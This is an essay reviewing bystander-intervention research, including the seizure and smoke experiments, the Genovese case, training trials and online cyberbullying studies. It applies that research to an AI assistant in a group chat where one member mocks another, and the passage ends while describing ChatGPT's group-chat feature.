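# Bystander intervention research applied to AI assistants in group chats

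## What bystander research found, and the tactics built on it

Bystander research is the part of social psychology that examines whether people who witness someone in trouble help or do nothing. It began in New York in the 1960s with staged emergencies. Trainers later drew on it for courses on intervening in harassment and violence, and reduced the options to a short list of tactics. The research and courses were designed for people, but an AI assistant in a group chat can now be present when one member mistreats another, and somebody has to decide what it should do.

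In an invented example, nine members of an amateur choir share a chat with an AI assistant that one of them added to keep track of rehearsal dates. Dana posts a recording of her solo. Marcus cuts out the two seconds in which her voice cracks, posts the clip with a caption, and suggests that she mime at the concert. Two members reply with laughing emojis. The other five open the chat but write nothing, and Dana doesn't respond. The assistant receives every message in the chat and could reply.

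Dana is the target and Marcus is the attacker, a term that describes what he is doing now and isn't a settled judgment of him. The seven other members are bystanders, and so is the assistant. It is a group AI assistant, meaning an AI system that participates visibly in a chat shared by several people. Almost none of the early research concerns such systems, or chats at all (studies of people who witness attacks online came later). But the research does offer an account of the five silent members.

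### The seizure experiment

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, tested whether each witness to an emergency is less likely to help, or slower to help, when there are more witnesses. At the time, people usually blamed a witness's failure to act on apathy or the moral decay of big cities. The experiment needed an emergency that seemed real and witnesses who couldn't find out what the others were doing.

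They recruited 72 psychology students at New York University, 59 women and 13 men. An assistant led each student into a small room with headphones and a microphone. Over the intercom, an experimenter explained that a group would discuss the personal problems of college life, that everyone had a separate room to spare them embarrassment, and that he would not be listening. A switching device gave each speaker about two minutes and kept all the other microphones off. In fact, there was no group, and every voice except the student's own came from a tape.

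A young man spoke first. He said he was finding it hard to adjust to New York and admitted, with obvious embarrassment, that he was prone to seizures. The others took their turns, the student last. On the young man's second turn, he began calmly, then grew loud and incoherent, asked for help, choked, said he was going to die and went quiet. The researchers measured how long the student took to leave the room. Their assistant was sitting at the end of the hall. After six minutes they ended the experiment and explained the deception.

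They varied how many other people the student believed were listening. Of the students who thought they alone could hear the fit, 85% reported it before the man's voice cut out, compared with 62% of those who believed one other person was listening and 31% of those who believed four others were. Average response times rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then to 166. All the students who thought they were the only listener eventually reported the fit, compared with 62% of those who believed four others had heard it. No student who had let three minutes pass without acting did anything after that.

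The groups were small (13, 26 and 13 students), so the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the effect. It made no detectable difference whether the other supposed listener was a woman, a man or a premedical student who worked in an emergency ward, though only five students heard the premedical version. Personality tests did not predict who helped. The students who stayed in their rooms did not seem indifferent. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and asked the experimenter whether the man was all right. Darley and Latané concluded that these students were still torn between the shame of doing nothing and the fear of making fools of themselves, and had never decided against helping.

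The figures show that students acted differently when they believed others were listening, yet these students said afterwards that they had been aware of the others and that it had made no difference. A bystander's own account of why he kept quiet is therefore weak evidence about the cause. The same caution applies to surveys that ask people what they would do, or why they did not do it.

Each student on the intercom sat alone and could not see the others' faces, as in a group chat. Unlike the intercom, a chat shows who has replied and lets anyone write at any time. The seizure also had no attacker. Helping meant walking down a corridor to tell somebody in charge, which Darley and Latané distinguished from direct intervention such as breaking up a fight. The students did not have to contradict anyone or face the group the next day.

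### Five steps and three inhibitors

Latané and Darley later described helping as a sequence of decisions, now known as the five-step model. A bystander has to notice the event, interpret it as one in which someone needs help, take responsibility for helping, know what to do, and act. Failure at any step can lead to inaction, and the failures look the same from outside. In the choir chat, Dana sees five people say nothing, each for a different reason. One scrolls past without playing the clip. Another plays it and takes it for banter between friends. The tenor who has known Marcus longest assumes the conductor will deal with him. A fourth member wants to help but doesn't know what to write, and the fifth types a sentence and deletes it.

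Psychologists usually name three inhibitors that make the presence of other people push a witness towards inaction.

Diffusion of responsibility means that each witness feels less obliged to act because others could act instead. The seizure experiment comes close to isolating this effect, since the students knew that others were there but could not see or hear how they reacted. Darley and Latané added that blame for doing nothing also spreads across the group, and that a witness who cannot observe the others can tell himself that somebody must already be helping.

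Pluralistic ignorance requires witnesses who can observe one another, because each takes the others' silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. Latané and Darley produced it by letting smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone noticed the smoke within seconds and tended to report it. In five of eight groups, nobody had reported it by the end, even when it was irritating their eyes, and members of those groups preferred harmless explanations such as a leaking air conditioner. This inhibitor should matter in a group chat, where people can see that others are silent but not why.

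Evaluation apprehension is the fear that onlookers will judge you for stepping in. It can stop someone who has got through all the earlier steps, as in the example of the deleted sentence.

The three are easy to define and hard to tell apart in data. Ng and Clifton (2026), in *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects*, built a mathematical model in which only the fear of disapproval is at work, and the bystander effect (a given witness is less likely to help when other witnesses are present) comes out of it anyway. Suppose that each person who could disapprove of an intervention does so with probability r. With N such people, the chance that at least one of them disapproves is

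s = 1 − (1 − r)^N

A witness who intervenes gets a benefit B, such as pride, if everyone accepts the intervention, and suffers a harm H, such as embarrassment, if anyone condemns it. Doing nothing brings neither. If s is the chance that at least one person disapproves, the witness steps in when B(1 − s) − Hs > 0, or s < 1/(1 + x), where x is the ratio H/B. Experiments on gains and losses of money typically put x between 1.5 and 2.5. If x is 2, the witness acts only when s is below one third. Suppose the chance r that any one critic disapproves is 12%. With three potential critics, s is 32% and the witness acts. A fourth raises s to 40%, and the witness stays silent. In this model, adding a potential critic can silence the witness even if nobody feels less responsible or misreads anyone else.

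Ng and Clifton compared the model with a database of 42 experiments and field studies and found that it reproduced the general pattern. This doesn't establish that fear of disapproval is the true cause, because other inhibitors could also make helping decline as crowds grow. The cause matters in practice because the remedies differ. Naming one person to help counters diffusion of responsibility, while saying aloud that something is wrong counters pluralistic ignorance. The model concerns ambiguous, physically safe situations, such as offering a bus seat to someone who may be pregnant. Marcus's clip is closer to these than to an epileptic fit. For bullying, Ng and Clifton count the attacker as one more person who could condemn the intervention, so it takes fewer onlookers to silence a witness. In a further version of the model, people learn from how earlier interventions were received, and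 this learning makes the bystander effect worse.

### The Genovese story

Darley and Latané opened their paper with the murder of Kitty Genovese. Winston Moseley killed her near her home in Queens in March 1964, and two weeks later the *New York Times* reported that 38 of her neighbours had watched for more than half an hour without calling the police. The story prompted their research. In *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, Manning, Levine and Collins (2007) found it in all ten of the popular psychology textbooks they examined.

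They also examined the trial transcripts and other legal documents, and used the work of a local historian, Joseph De May. These sources supported very little of the story. Five neighbours from the overlooking flats testified. Three of them had seen Genovese and Moseley together, but none of the three reported seeing a stabbing. One had seen two people standing close together and gone back to bed. Another shouted at Moseley and scared him off, after which Genovese got up and walked unsteadily round the corner, out of sight of those windows. There were two attacks, not three, and the second took place inside a stairwell where almost nobody could have seen it. A former police officer, who was 15 at the time, later swore that his father had called the police after the first attack.

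In its 2016 obituary of Moseley, quoted in Poynter (2016), the *New York Times* conceded that its original article had "grossly exaggerated the number of witnesses and what they had perceived". According to the obituary, two people did call the police, and a 70-year-old woman went out and held Genovese until officers arrived.

None of this clears every neighbour. The assistant district attorney of the time believed that many people heard the screams, perhaps more than 38, and he did not call two witnesses because he thought their conduct would distract the jury. Manning and colleagues also say that the bystander effect found in experiments is robust and does not depend on the story that inspired the research. They object that the story led psychologists to see groups as a danger to people in need, and made them slow to ask when groups help.

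The corrected account also fits the five-step model better than the legend does. The man who shouted saw that it worked and that the victim got up and walked away, so he had some reason to think the matter was over. Most of the others had glimpsed something briefly or heard a noise in the night that could have been a quarrel. They had trouble interpreting what they saw and heard, which comes before any question of courage.

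### Less help from each, more help in all

Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, pooled 105 effect sizes from more than 7,700 participants and found an average effect of g = −0.35. This means that helping was about a third of a standard deviation lower when others were present, a real but fairly modest effect. If half of all lone witnesses would help, and willingness to help follows a bell curve, then roughly 36% would help when others are present.

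The bystander effect varied considerably around the average. Fischer and colleagues found it weaker when the situation seemed dangerous, when the perpetrator was present, and when intervening carried a physical risk. In some dangerous emergencies, the presence of others did not reduce helping at all. Fischer and colleagues favour the arousal-cost-reward model to explain why people help even though danger gives them a reason to keep away. People recognise a dangerous emergency faster and with less doubt, which settles the interpretation step. The recognition also agitates them more, and the agitation drives them to help. Other bystanders can also provide physical support, and the effect was weaker among bystanders who knew one another.

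According to these findings, the attacker's presence and the members' familiarity with each other should weaken the bystander effect in the choir chat. But nobody is in physical danger, the clip could pass for a joke, and the risk of objecting is social, which should strengthen the effect. The meta-analysis covers research from the 1960s to 2010, and its averages don't show which of these influences is stronger in a private chat.

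A separate mistake is to infer from the bystander effect that a target is worse off in a crowd. Suppose that n bystanders are present and that each helps with probability p, independently of the rest. Each one fails to help with probability 1 − p. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one helps is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

Darley and Latané gave this formula in a footnote. Applied to their figures for students who reported the fit before the voice cut out, it gives the following results.

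| People who hear the fit | Chance that a given one reports it in time | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

Each individual's willingness to help drops by almost two thirds, but the victim's chance of getting help hardly changes. With a smaller drop, that chance improves. If a lone witness helps 40% of the time and each of five witnesses helps only 20% of the time, the victim's chance of getting help rises from 40% to 67%. In the seizure experiment, however, the crowd delayed help. By 45 seconds into the fit, a single listener would have helped in about half of cases, and a group of five in none.

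The formula holds only if witnesses act independently. The experiment ensured this by having the students hear only tapes, but members of a chat watch one another. If all five witnesses in the last example wait for somebody else to go first, and would all follow if somebody did, they behave like one person and the target's chance falls back to 20%. Pluralistic ignorance makes witnesses depend on one another in this way, so the formula overestimates the target's chance most when silence is most visible.

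In *Would I be Helped?* (2020), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues coded surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from animated disagreements to serious violence. They counted bystanders as intervening if they made calming gestures, blocked or pulled away an aggressor, consoled a victim or gave practical help. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts. On average, 16 bystanders were present and nearly four intervened. Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would help by 10%. The likelihood of intervention did not differ significantly between the three cities, although people in Cape Town perceive their city as much less safe.

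Nearly four out of 16 bystanders helped, or about 23%. If each person had decided independently with that chance of helping, at least one person in a crowd of 16 would have helped about 98% of the time. The observed figure is lower, partly because some crowds were much smaller than average and perhaps also because bystanders based their decisions on what others did.

Philpot and colleagues measured whether anyone helped in each conflict, not how likely each individual was to help, so they say they did not test the bystander effect itself. Their result is consistent with the seizure experiment, because a smaller share of a larger crowd can still be several people. The 90.9% is well above earlier estimates, which ranged from about 11% in one set of case files to 74% in a later one, with observations of bar fights in between. Video shows small gestures that a police report leaves out. The cameras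 covered nightlife and business districts, and the coders counted everyone except the two original opponents as a bystander, including friends. The footage had no sound, so spoken interventions, the only kind available in a chat, went uncounted. Physical gestures, such as a calming hand on a friend's arm, have no obvious counterpart in a chat.

### Direct, distract, delegate, delay, document

If particular obstacles keep bystanders silent, training can try to remove them. Bystander programmes tell people what an attack looks like and that it is their business, and give them something to do. The best-known list of actions has five items and developed in stages. Green Dot, an American programme against sexual and dating violence, taught three of them: direct, distract and delegate. Its name comes from a picture of a campus on which red dots stand for acts of violence and green dots for bystanders'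 acts against it. According to *Bystander Programs*, a critical assessment of such training, more than 100 colleges and universities have used Green Dot.

Hollaback!, an organisation that campaigned against harassment in public places and now goes by the name Right To Be, worked with Green Dot from 2012. It added delay in 2015 and document in 2017. In 2020 it adapted the list, by then known as the 5Ds, to online harassment together with the writers' organisation PEN America. Someone who wanted to help Dana could send any of these messages:

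| Tactic | Where it goes | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The group, or Marcus in private | "Marcus, that clip makes fun of Dana. Please take it down." |
| Distract | The group | "Dana, do you still have the sheet music for Thursday? I've lost my copy." |
| Delegate | The group's administrator, in private | "Marcus is mocking Dana's solo in the choir chat. Could you step in?" |
| Delay | Dana, in private, the next morning | "I saw what Marcus posted last night and it wasn't okay. Would anything help?" |
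| Document | Dana, in private | "I saved the clip and the replies with their times. Do you want them, or should I delete them?" |

Direct means telling the attacker, publicly or privately, that the behaviour should stop. It is the tactic most people think of, and the one Right To Be hedges with the most conditions. A bystander should first ask whether both she and the target are physically safe, whether the situation seems unlikely to escalate, and whether the target seems to want someone to speak up. If the answer to all of that is yes, she should say something short and refuse to be drawn into a debate, since arguments are how these situations escalate. After that her attention belongs to the target. (Researchers have also built bots that reply to attackers on public platforms, which is a different setting from a chat among acquaintances.)

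Distract means interrupting the attack by changing the subject or the mood without naming the attack. Right To Be advises bystanders to ignore the attacker and talk to the target about something unrelated. On a street, that could mean asking for directions or dropping a coffee. The tactic is appealing because nobody has to know that the bystander intervened, but this also means that the attacker gets no feedback on the behaviour and other witnesses can't tell whether anyone objected. If the choir is quiet because of pluralistic ignorance, asking about sheet music won't correct it.

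Delegate means asking for help from someone in a better position to act. The bystander should say clearly what is happening and what kind of help would be useful. Asking a particular person also counters diffusion of responsibility, because that person is no longer just one onlooker among many. Right To Be advises bystanders not to call the police unless the target has asked them to, because some targets have good reason to fear the police more than the harasser.

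Delay means checking in with the target after the event. It removes the time pressure that makes the other tactics hard, and people who froze can still use it. The bystander can acknowledge that the attack happened and was wrong, ask what would help, and offer to help with a report.

Document means keeping a record for the target to use as they choose. Right To Be says a bystander should do this only if somebody is already helping, since filming a person who is getting no help can add to the harm, and should never post or use the record without the target's permission. This tactic changes more than the others in a text chat. Messages stay in the chat until somebody deletes them, so the bystander mainly has to preserve the existing record, and the main risk is that other people will see it.

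Trainers do not all define "direct" intervention the same way. Stockton University's *Green Dot Bystander Intervention Program* counts walking up to a student and asking "Are you okay?" as direct, whereas Right To Be uses the word for confronting the person doing the harm. A finding about "direct intervention" can therefore concern a rebuke to the attacker or a kind word to the target, which are very different messages to post in a chat.

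Right To Be, which teaches the 5Ds, says that they are safe by design and that four of the five are indirect. This describes what the designers intended. For online use, it also warns that harassers can quickly target anyone who intervenes in public, and it tells bystanders to secure their own accounts first and never to abuse the abuser.

### What the trials of training measured

Researchers have tested bystander training in randomised trials, mostly in American schools and universities and mostly with programmes aimed at preventing sexual and dating violence. Kettrey, Marx and Tanner-Smith (2019) reviewed this work in *Effects of bystander programs on the prevention of sexual assault* for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that produces systematic reviews in social policy. They found that the programmes increased bystander intervention, but found no evidence that the programmes affected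 how many participants commit sexual assault. Effects on knowledge and attitudes varied by measure.

Those results are less discouraging than they may sound, because the training is for witnesses, and it would be odd to expect it to reform the people who commit assaults. The review supports the narrow claim that people who take a course step in more often, but that doesn't establish whether stepping in helped anyone.

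In the largest single test, which comes closer to that question, researchers randomly assigned 26 Kentucky high schools, half to Green Dot and half to a control group. In the Green Dot schools, educators gave presentations to everyone and trained the students who had the most influence on their peers. Coker, Bush and colleagues (2018), in *Bystander Program Effectiveness to Reduce Violence Acceptance*, used 73,044 anonymous student surveys from the springs of 2010 to 2014 to study whether students became less accepting of dating and sexual violence. *Bystander Intervention Efficacy to Reduce Teen Dating Violence Among High School Youth*, a later analysis of the same trial, reports that earlier evaluations had found that students in the Green Dot schools committed and suffered significantly less physical and psychological dating violence.

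The Kentucky result need not contradict the Campbell review, because the two measured different things. Kettrey and colleagues looked at sexual assault, while the Kentucky result concerns physical and psychological violence between dating partners across whole schools, including untrained students. If a programme works by changing what people at a school tolerate, the change should show up in a school-wide count.

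It is less clear what links the training to the fall in violence. *The Safe Sport Allies bystander training*, a paper on a similar programme for youth sports clubs, notes that although Green Dot is about bystander behaviour, the trial's main outcomes were rates of violence. One of the earlier evaluations did trace part of the effect on sexual violence to changes in bystander behaviour and in the acceptance of violence, but it relied on students' survey reports of their own conduct. *Bystander Programs* mentions another weakness, a response rate below 50% in the research behind Green Dot.

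Monash University's *From passive observers to active supporters* summarises a meta-analysis of programmes for bystanders to bullying. Encouraging empathy produced good results, though weaker ones online, where social cues are harder to see. Shorter and more focused programmes in small groups did better, and older participants, such as university students, responded more strongly than younger ones.

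This research offers little help in choosing between the messages in the table above. A trial of training compares people who took a course with people who did not, and the course teaches its tactics as a set. Green Dot, for example, teaches direct, distract and delegate together, and students can use whichever seems right. When violence in a school then falls, researchers can't tell how much each tactic contributed. To learn whether Dana would be better off with a public rebuke to Marcus or a private message the next morning, they would have to vary the tactic and then ask people in Dana's position. Trials of bystander training have seldom done either.

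## What members of a group chat do when one of them is attacked

Trials of bystander training follow people who have taken a course, but most members of most group chats have not. An assistant that joins a chat will therefore usually be among people who respond to attacks without training. Researchers have studied these responses by asking people what they would do if someone were attacked in a chat, and by staging attacks and observing what people do. People behave much worse in the staged attacks than the answers to the hypothetical questions suggest.

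### Staged attacks in 230 QQ groups

For *Qualitative analyses on the classification model of bystander behavior in cyberbullying*, Rong, Chu and Zhao (2023) staged attacks in 230 group chats on QQ, a Chinese messaging service. Each experimenter opened two accounts, one for the attacker and one for the target, with neutral avatars and no real personal details. The experimenters joined groups about fan gossip, exams, online games, films and television, leisure, and making friends in the same city. The number of people online in each group ranged from fewer than five to more than a thousand.

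The experimenters used eight short scripts. The attacker tagged the target to make clear who was being attacked, and each exchange lasted at most a minute. The experimenters recorded what other members wrote in the first five minutes, then checked again two hours later and once more six to twelve hours after that.

Of the roughly 74,700 people online in these groups, 231 spoke, or about 0.3%. The average group had 325 people online and one speaker. If the speakers had been spread across the groups at random, more than a third of the groups would have stayed silent, and the real share was probably higher, since one reply tends to draw another. In the street footage that Philpot and colleagues coded, nearly four bystanders out of 16 stepped in. The comparison is a little unfair to the chat members, because somebody logged in to QQ may not see the attack, while somebody standing next to a fight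 knows about it.

Rong and colleagues coded 330 replies, more than the number of speakers. The largest group, 100 replies, offered the target answers, suggestions or comfort. Another 80 confronted the attacker moderately, but 37 of these were only a row of dots, which the coders read as speechlessness. Only 14 politely told the attacker that the message was wrong, and ten demanded better behaviour. Seven changed the subject and three tried a joke, so the tactic that trainers call distraction was rare. Sixteen called for an administrator. Of the 46 replies that backed the attacker, 31 came from people enjoying the attack ("hahahaha") and five joined in the abuse. The remaining 52 expressed confusion or alarm, such as a line of question marks.

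The coders judged a further 36 replies excessive because they taunted, abused or berated the attacker. These made up 31% of the 116 replies that confronted the attacker, and they matter because they can start a second fight. But the percentage depends on where the coders drew the line between moderate and excessive. They classed "That's not a very nice thing to say, is it?" as moderate and "How can you do that?" as excessive. Fourteen of the 36 were rhetorical questions like the second, and counting them as moderate would cut the excessive share to 19%. Rong and colleagues say the distinction needs sharper criteria.

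The experiment has other weaknesses. The two accounts were newcomers, so most members were watching strangers. Rong and colleagues concede that the scripts were a little unrealistic and that members could easily see through them. They discarded replies from people who said so, but could not exclude those who noticed and stayed silent. Nobody had consented beforehand, and the researchers explained the experiment to the groups only afterwards. The silent 99.7% also includes people who read the attack and decided against replying, people who found it hours later, and people who never saw it. The figure therefore reflects what a target would see on the screen, but is a poor measure of how many people chose not to respond.

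### What people say they would do

For the same paper, 434 Chinese college students looked at screenshots of attacks in a chat group, imagined they were members, and typed what they would normally do. The coders sorted these answers into the same broad categories.

| Type of reply | Questionnaire (679 coded answers) | Real groups (330 coded replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed the target | 36% | 30% |
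| Confronted the attacker moderately | 36% | 24% |
| Turned to an administrator or friends | 2% | 5% |
| Confronted the attacker excessively | 10% | 11% |
| Backed the attacker | 3% | 14% |
| Neutral | 13% | 16% |

In the neutral row, the questionnaire figure counts students who said they would do nothing or wait, but the figure for the real groups counts only visible replies. It leaves out the tens of thousands of people who wrote nothing, which is the biggest difference between the two. The questionnaire also pushed students towards action by requiring an answer of at least ten words. Very few students expected to side with the attacker, but one in seven of the real replies did, mostly with laughter, possibly because people don't think of laughing as taking sides.

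People also proposed private messages more often than they sent them. In the questionnaire, 39 answers proposed helping the target in a private chat and 32 proposed speaking to the attacker there, together about a tenth of the total. In the real groups, Rong and colleagues saw no private messages. They controlled the attacker's and the target's accounts, so they would have received any message to either, but not one from a member to an administrator. They suspect that people did not know the two accounts well enough to write to them, since some students had said in the questionnaire that they would sooner message an acquaintance. Members of a choir, who all have each other's numbers, might therefore send private messages when members of a QQ fan group would not. The two samples also differed, since only students filled in the questionnaire, so people overstating their willingness to help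 explains only part of the difference between the questionnaire and the real groups.

### A hostile chat monitor

Kelly Dillon and Brad Bushman designed an experiment to distinguish people who missed an attack from people who saw it and kept quiet. According to Ohio State University's *Cyberbystanders* (2015), 221 students believed they were testing a support chat while they filled in personality surveys. The chat included a monitor who answered questions and another apparent participant, both of whom were part of the experiment. After three minutes, this participant had trouble with the survey, and the monitor became increasingly hostile, asked how anyone who couldn't take a survey had got into college, and finished with "Figure it out yourself." The monitor attacked the participant again three minutes later. The participant never answered back.

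In a pilot study with 15 students, 13 minimised the chat window because it distracted them, according to the method section reprinted in *A Chat With The Researcher Who Found Online Bystanders Won’t Stop Bullying* (2015). The final version therefore kept the window on students' screens by telling them to post in the chat at three points during the survey. Even with these prompts, only about 68% of the students said afterwards that they had noticed the two rounds of abuse.

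Only one in ten of those who noticed replied in the chat. More than half of these reprimanded the monitor, and a quarter insulted the monitor, with lines such as "I can smell the odor of loser from you." A few offered the target technical help or encouragement. The university's accounts differ on the one-in-ten figure, as Ohio State University's *Online Bullying* reports it as 10.4% of all 241 students, not just of those who noticed. Either way, only about 15 to 25 people replied. If nobody both reprimanded and insulted the monitor, about 30% of the confrontations were insults, which is very close to the QQ figure, but with so few people the match could easily be luck.

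Most of the students who noticed but did not reply had still decided that the monitor was behaving badly. When the researchers later asked everyone to grade the monitor and say whether they would recommend the chat, nearly 70% of these students gave bad marks or advised against the chat. Dillon and Bushman count this as indirect intervention. It was unusually easy to do, because the students had known from the start that they would evaluate the monitor and the researchers gave them the means, whereas nobody will ask the choir to grade Marcus. Many students who had not confronted the monitor said at the end that they had wanted to respond but weren't sure what to do.

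### Whether more witnesses means less help

According to Hayes (2019), in a report for the Crime Victims' Institute, Markey conducted the first study of the bystander effect online in 2000. Davidovic, Talbot and colleagues (2023) report in *To intervene or not to intervene* that it covered 400 existing chat groups with 4,833 people in them. People got help more slowly when others were present, but they got a faster response when they asked a particular participant by name. Naming someone is the classic remedy for diffusion of responsibility, and Markey's result suggests that it works in text. However, the participants were responding to a request for help and did not have to contradict an attacker.

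*Prosocial priming and bystander effect in an online context* (Scaffidi Abbate, Misuraca and colleagues, 2022) reports an e-mail experiment at the University of Palermo. Students received a message from a supposed former student who needed some lecture slides. Of those who appeared to be the only recipient, 36% sent the slides, compared with 12.5% of those who could see that 14 others had received the message. The difference disappeared when the message mentioned altruism and solidarity and included a matching picture (39% helped when they appeared to be the only recipient and 43% when they could see others). Each of the four groups had only 40 to 50 students, and the researchers couldn't check who had opened the e-mail, so the experiment doesn't prove that adding kind words to a group chat gets people to help.

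In *Bystanding or standing by?*, Obermaier, Fawzi and Koch (2014) showed students a screenshot of a university Facebook group in which a member called Michi asked for lecture notes and another member replied with harsh insults. The screenshot also showed how many people had seen the posts. In the first experiment, with 66 students, this number was either 24 or 5,025, and it made no detectable difference to whether students felt responsible or said they would intervene. The students had rated even 24 as more than a few, so the researchers suspected that the smaller number was too big.

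The second experiment, with 266 students, used 2, 24, 224 or 5,025 witnesses and either a harsh or a milder insult. The students' sense of responsibility did not fall steadily as the number of witnesses grew. On a five-point scale, it averaged 2.50 with two witnesses, 1.95 with 24, 2.37 with 224 and 2.12 with 5,025, and the result for 224 was not significantly different from the result for two. When Obermaier and colleagues compared two witnesses with 5,025, the larger audience reduced the intention to help, but only indirectly, by lowering the sense of responsibility. A harsher insult had an opposite effect of about the same strength. It looked more like an emergency, so students felt more responsible and were more likely to say they would step in.

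Obermaier and colleagues measured intentions with a single question, and the students were imagining a group of strangers. The analysis also included only people who could recall the number of witnesses to within about 20%. The researchers recruited 440 students for the second experiment and ended up with 266. They accept that they may have overestimated the influence of the number of witnesses, since people who don't notice the number can hardly feel less responsible because of it. For a small private chat, the most relevant result is the drop between two witnesses and 24. The choir falls within that range, but the experiment can't show where in the range the drop occurs.

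*To Ignore, to Join in, or to Intervene?* (Arató, Németh and Macaulay, 2026) cites some results in which a more public attack drew more help and others in which it drew less. Part of the explanation is that "more witnesses" can mean a counter on a screen, a list of addresses or a description of an attack as public. People also regard public attacks as worse, as did the 314 Hungarian pupils surveyed for the paper. An audience can therefore make an attack seem more severe while lowering each person's sense of responsibility, and the balance between these effects will vary from study to study.

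Social pressure from an audience can also help either the attacker or the target. *Factors influencing negative cyber-bystander behavior* (Jeyagobi, Munusamy and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 27 studies. In one, friends of the attacker tended to stay passive if nobody else was watching, but defended the target if others were. In another, witnesses were more passive when the attack was private, perhaps because nobody was there to hold them to a norm. A third found that a witness's own anonymity mattered more than the number of other witnesses. People were also more likely to join in or ignore an attack if their close friends did. The silence in the choir chat may depend less on how many people are in it than on their relationship to the two who laughed.

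### Friends of the target and friends of the attacker

QQ groups and invented Facebook groups lack the history that members of a private chat have with each other. In the studies that Jeyagobi and colleagues reviewed, people helped less when they did not know the target well or disliked them, and friends of the attacker were more likely to ignore the attack or encourage it. Closeness to the target seems to affect several steps in a witness's decision to help. It makes the witness feel responsible, may make the same words look more serious, and gives the witness someone to ask when the meaning is unclear.

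Davidovic and colleagues heard much the same in eight focus groups in Britain with 67 people aged 18 to 25. In every group, people commonly said it was not their place to step in for a stranger. They said they could tell whether a remark would hurt a friend. Someone who knows that Dana has been anxious about her voice for years will read Marcus's caption differently from someone who joined the choir in September. Davidovic and colleagues conclude that closeness matters more as a source of context than as a shared identity.

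In a small group, though, most people who know the target also know the attacker. The tenor is close to Marcus and sings with Dana every week. The research on friendship mostly covers one relationship at a time, and much of it comes from surveys of schoolchildren, so it doesn't settle what the tenor will do. Fischer and colleagues' finding about bystanders who know one another doesn't settle it either, because it doesn't cover bystanders who have a friendship with the attacker to protect.

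### Why young adults keep quiet

The focus groups covered social media in general, including abuse of celebrities, so only some of what participants said applies to a chat among acquaintances. Participants found it hard to tell banter from harassment without seeing the target's reaction. They also thought it soon became too late to respond to an attack. One was likely to respond "quite quickly or not at all", and another saw no point in replying after three hours. Members of a chat read it at different times, so anyone who opens it late may decide it is too late to respond.

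One participant said that the first objection was the hardest to write, and many feared that they would be abused themselves if they objected. Another felt there was no point in objecting after 20 people already had. Together, these attitudes leave few moments when a person is willing to object. Most preferred to write privately to the target or report the attack anonymously, and some asked the target before saying anything in public. They worried that a public reply would "fuel the fire". One woman who had been a target said that even kind private messages had made her feel worse because they showed her who had seen the abuse.

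All of this evidence is self-reported. Yang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Attention*, watched 34 people aged 18 to 34 deal with attacks on a simulated social media site, where language models played the attackers, the targets and the other bystanders. The researchers built three versions of the site, and each new version was meant to remove the obstacle that had stopped people from intervening in the previous one.

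In the first version, attacks appeared among ordinary posts. The six participants spent seconds on each post and scrolled past attacks that they easily recognised when the researchers later asked them to slow down. In the second version, the researchers removed the ordinary posts and coloured the attacks red. All eight participants noticed every attack, and one of them objected publicly. The third version added a checklist that suggested posting publicly. Even with these aids, three of the 28 people who used the second or third version messaged the characters for over half an hour while confusing the attacker with the target or otherwise losing track of who was who.

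People who had noticed an attack often thought about themselves first. "I'm not the type that speaks up," one said. Once they turned their attention to the people involved, they usually wrote privately to the target and then to the attacker. They commented publicly last, if at all. Many saw no use in a public comment because they assumed only the attacker would read it, but some changed their minds when they realised that it could also show onlookers that the behaviour was unacceptable. One participant thought for more than 15 minutes before posting "This is not right". Another said "It's just not something I do" and wouldn't comment publicly, despite thinking it was the best approach.

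Yang and colleagues report that these shifts of attention always came in the same order. The study's design may partly explain this, because there was no comparison group and the checklist steered people towards public comments. The failures are more convincing than the successes, because some participants missed the bullying even though they knew they would see it simulated and that a researcher was observing them. Their readiness to write private messages is harder to trust, since the characters always replied and nobody had to face them at work the next day. Rong and colleagues saw no such messages on QQ, where the people seemed real.

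### Which step fails

By a rough count from Dillon and Bushman's figures, about 32 of every 100 students never noticed the abuse, and seven to ten replied in the chat. About 40 stayed silent but later rated the monitor or the chat poorly, and the remaining 15 to 20 neither replied nor gave a poor rating. The largest group had noticed the attack and disapproved of it, but stopped at one of the last three steps of the five-step model.

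Bystanders most likely stay passive because they don't feel responsible for helping. In Obermaier and colleagues' experiments, feeling responsible was the best predictor of whether students said they would step in, and the size of the audience and the severity of the insult affected their answers by changing how responsible they felt. In one survey of 9- to 16-year-olds that Jeyagobi and colleagues reviewed, 49% gave as a reason for passivity that helping was not their responsibility, compared with 32% who cited fear of retaliation and 31% who cited lack of skill. Not knowing what to do is nearly as likely a reason. In another survey, 51% of the pupils who had not intervened said that they hadn't known how. People's accounts of their own motives are often unreliable, but these surveys agree with the experiments.

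In large, busy groups, more people probably fail to notice the attack, though the QQ experiment can't show how many. In a small chat whose members read everything, fewer people miss it, but more may fail to recognize it as an attack, since friends also insult each other for fun. The Hungarian pupils said they would most likely comfort a target who was upset and ignore an attack on one who wasn't. Dana has written nothing since the clip went up, so she has given the others no sign of whether she is upset.

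## Noticing an attack and deciding whether it calls for a response

A choir member can miss Marcus's clip by not opening the chat, and an AI assistant misses it if the chat app doesn't pass it the message. If the assistant does receive the message, it has to interpret it, which is the second step of the five-step model. It also has to interpret every other message in the chat, and nearly all of them are harmless.

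### What the assistants can read

An assistant can notice an attack only if it receives messages that aren't addressed to it, since attackers have no reason to address it. But if it receives every message, a company's software processes the private conversation of every member, including those who never wanted an assistant. The main products differ in which messages the assistant receives, and several changed this during 2026.

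ChatGPT's group chats were the closest match to the choir. According to OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), a user could invite up to 20 people, and ChatGPT decided from the context of the conversation when to respond and when to stay quiet. The feature lasted less than eight months. Users have been unable to create or join group chats since 9 July 2026, and OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* says existing ones will become read-only.

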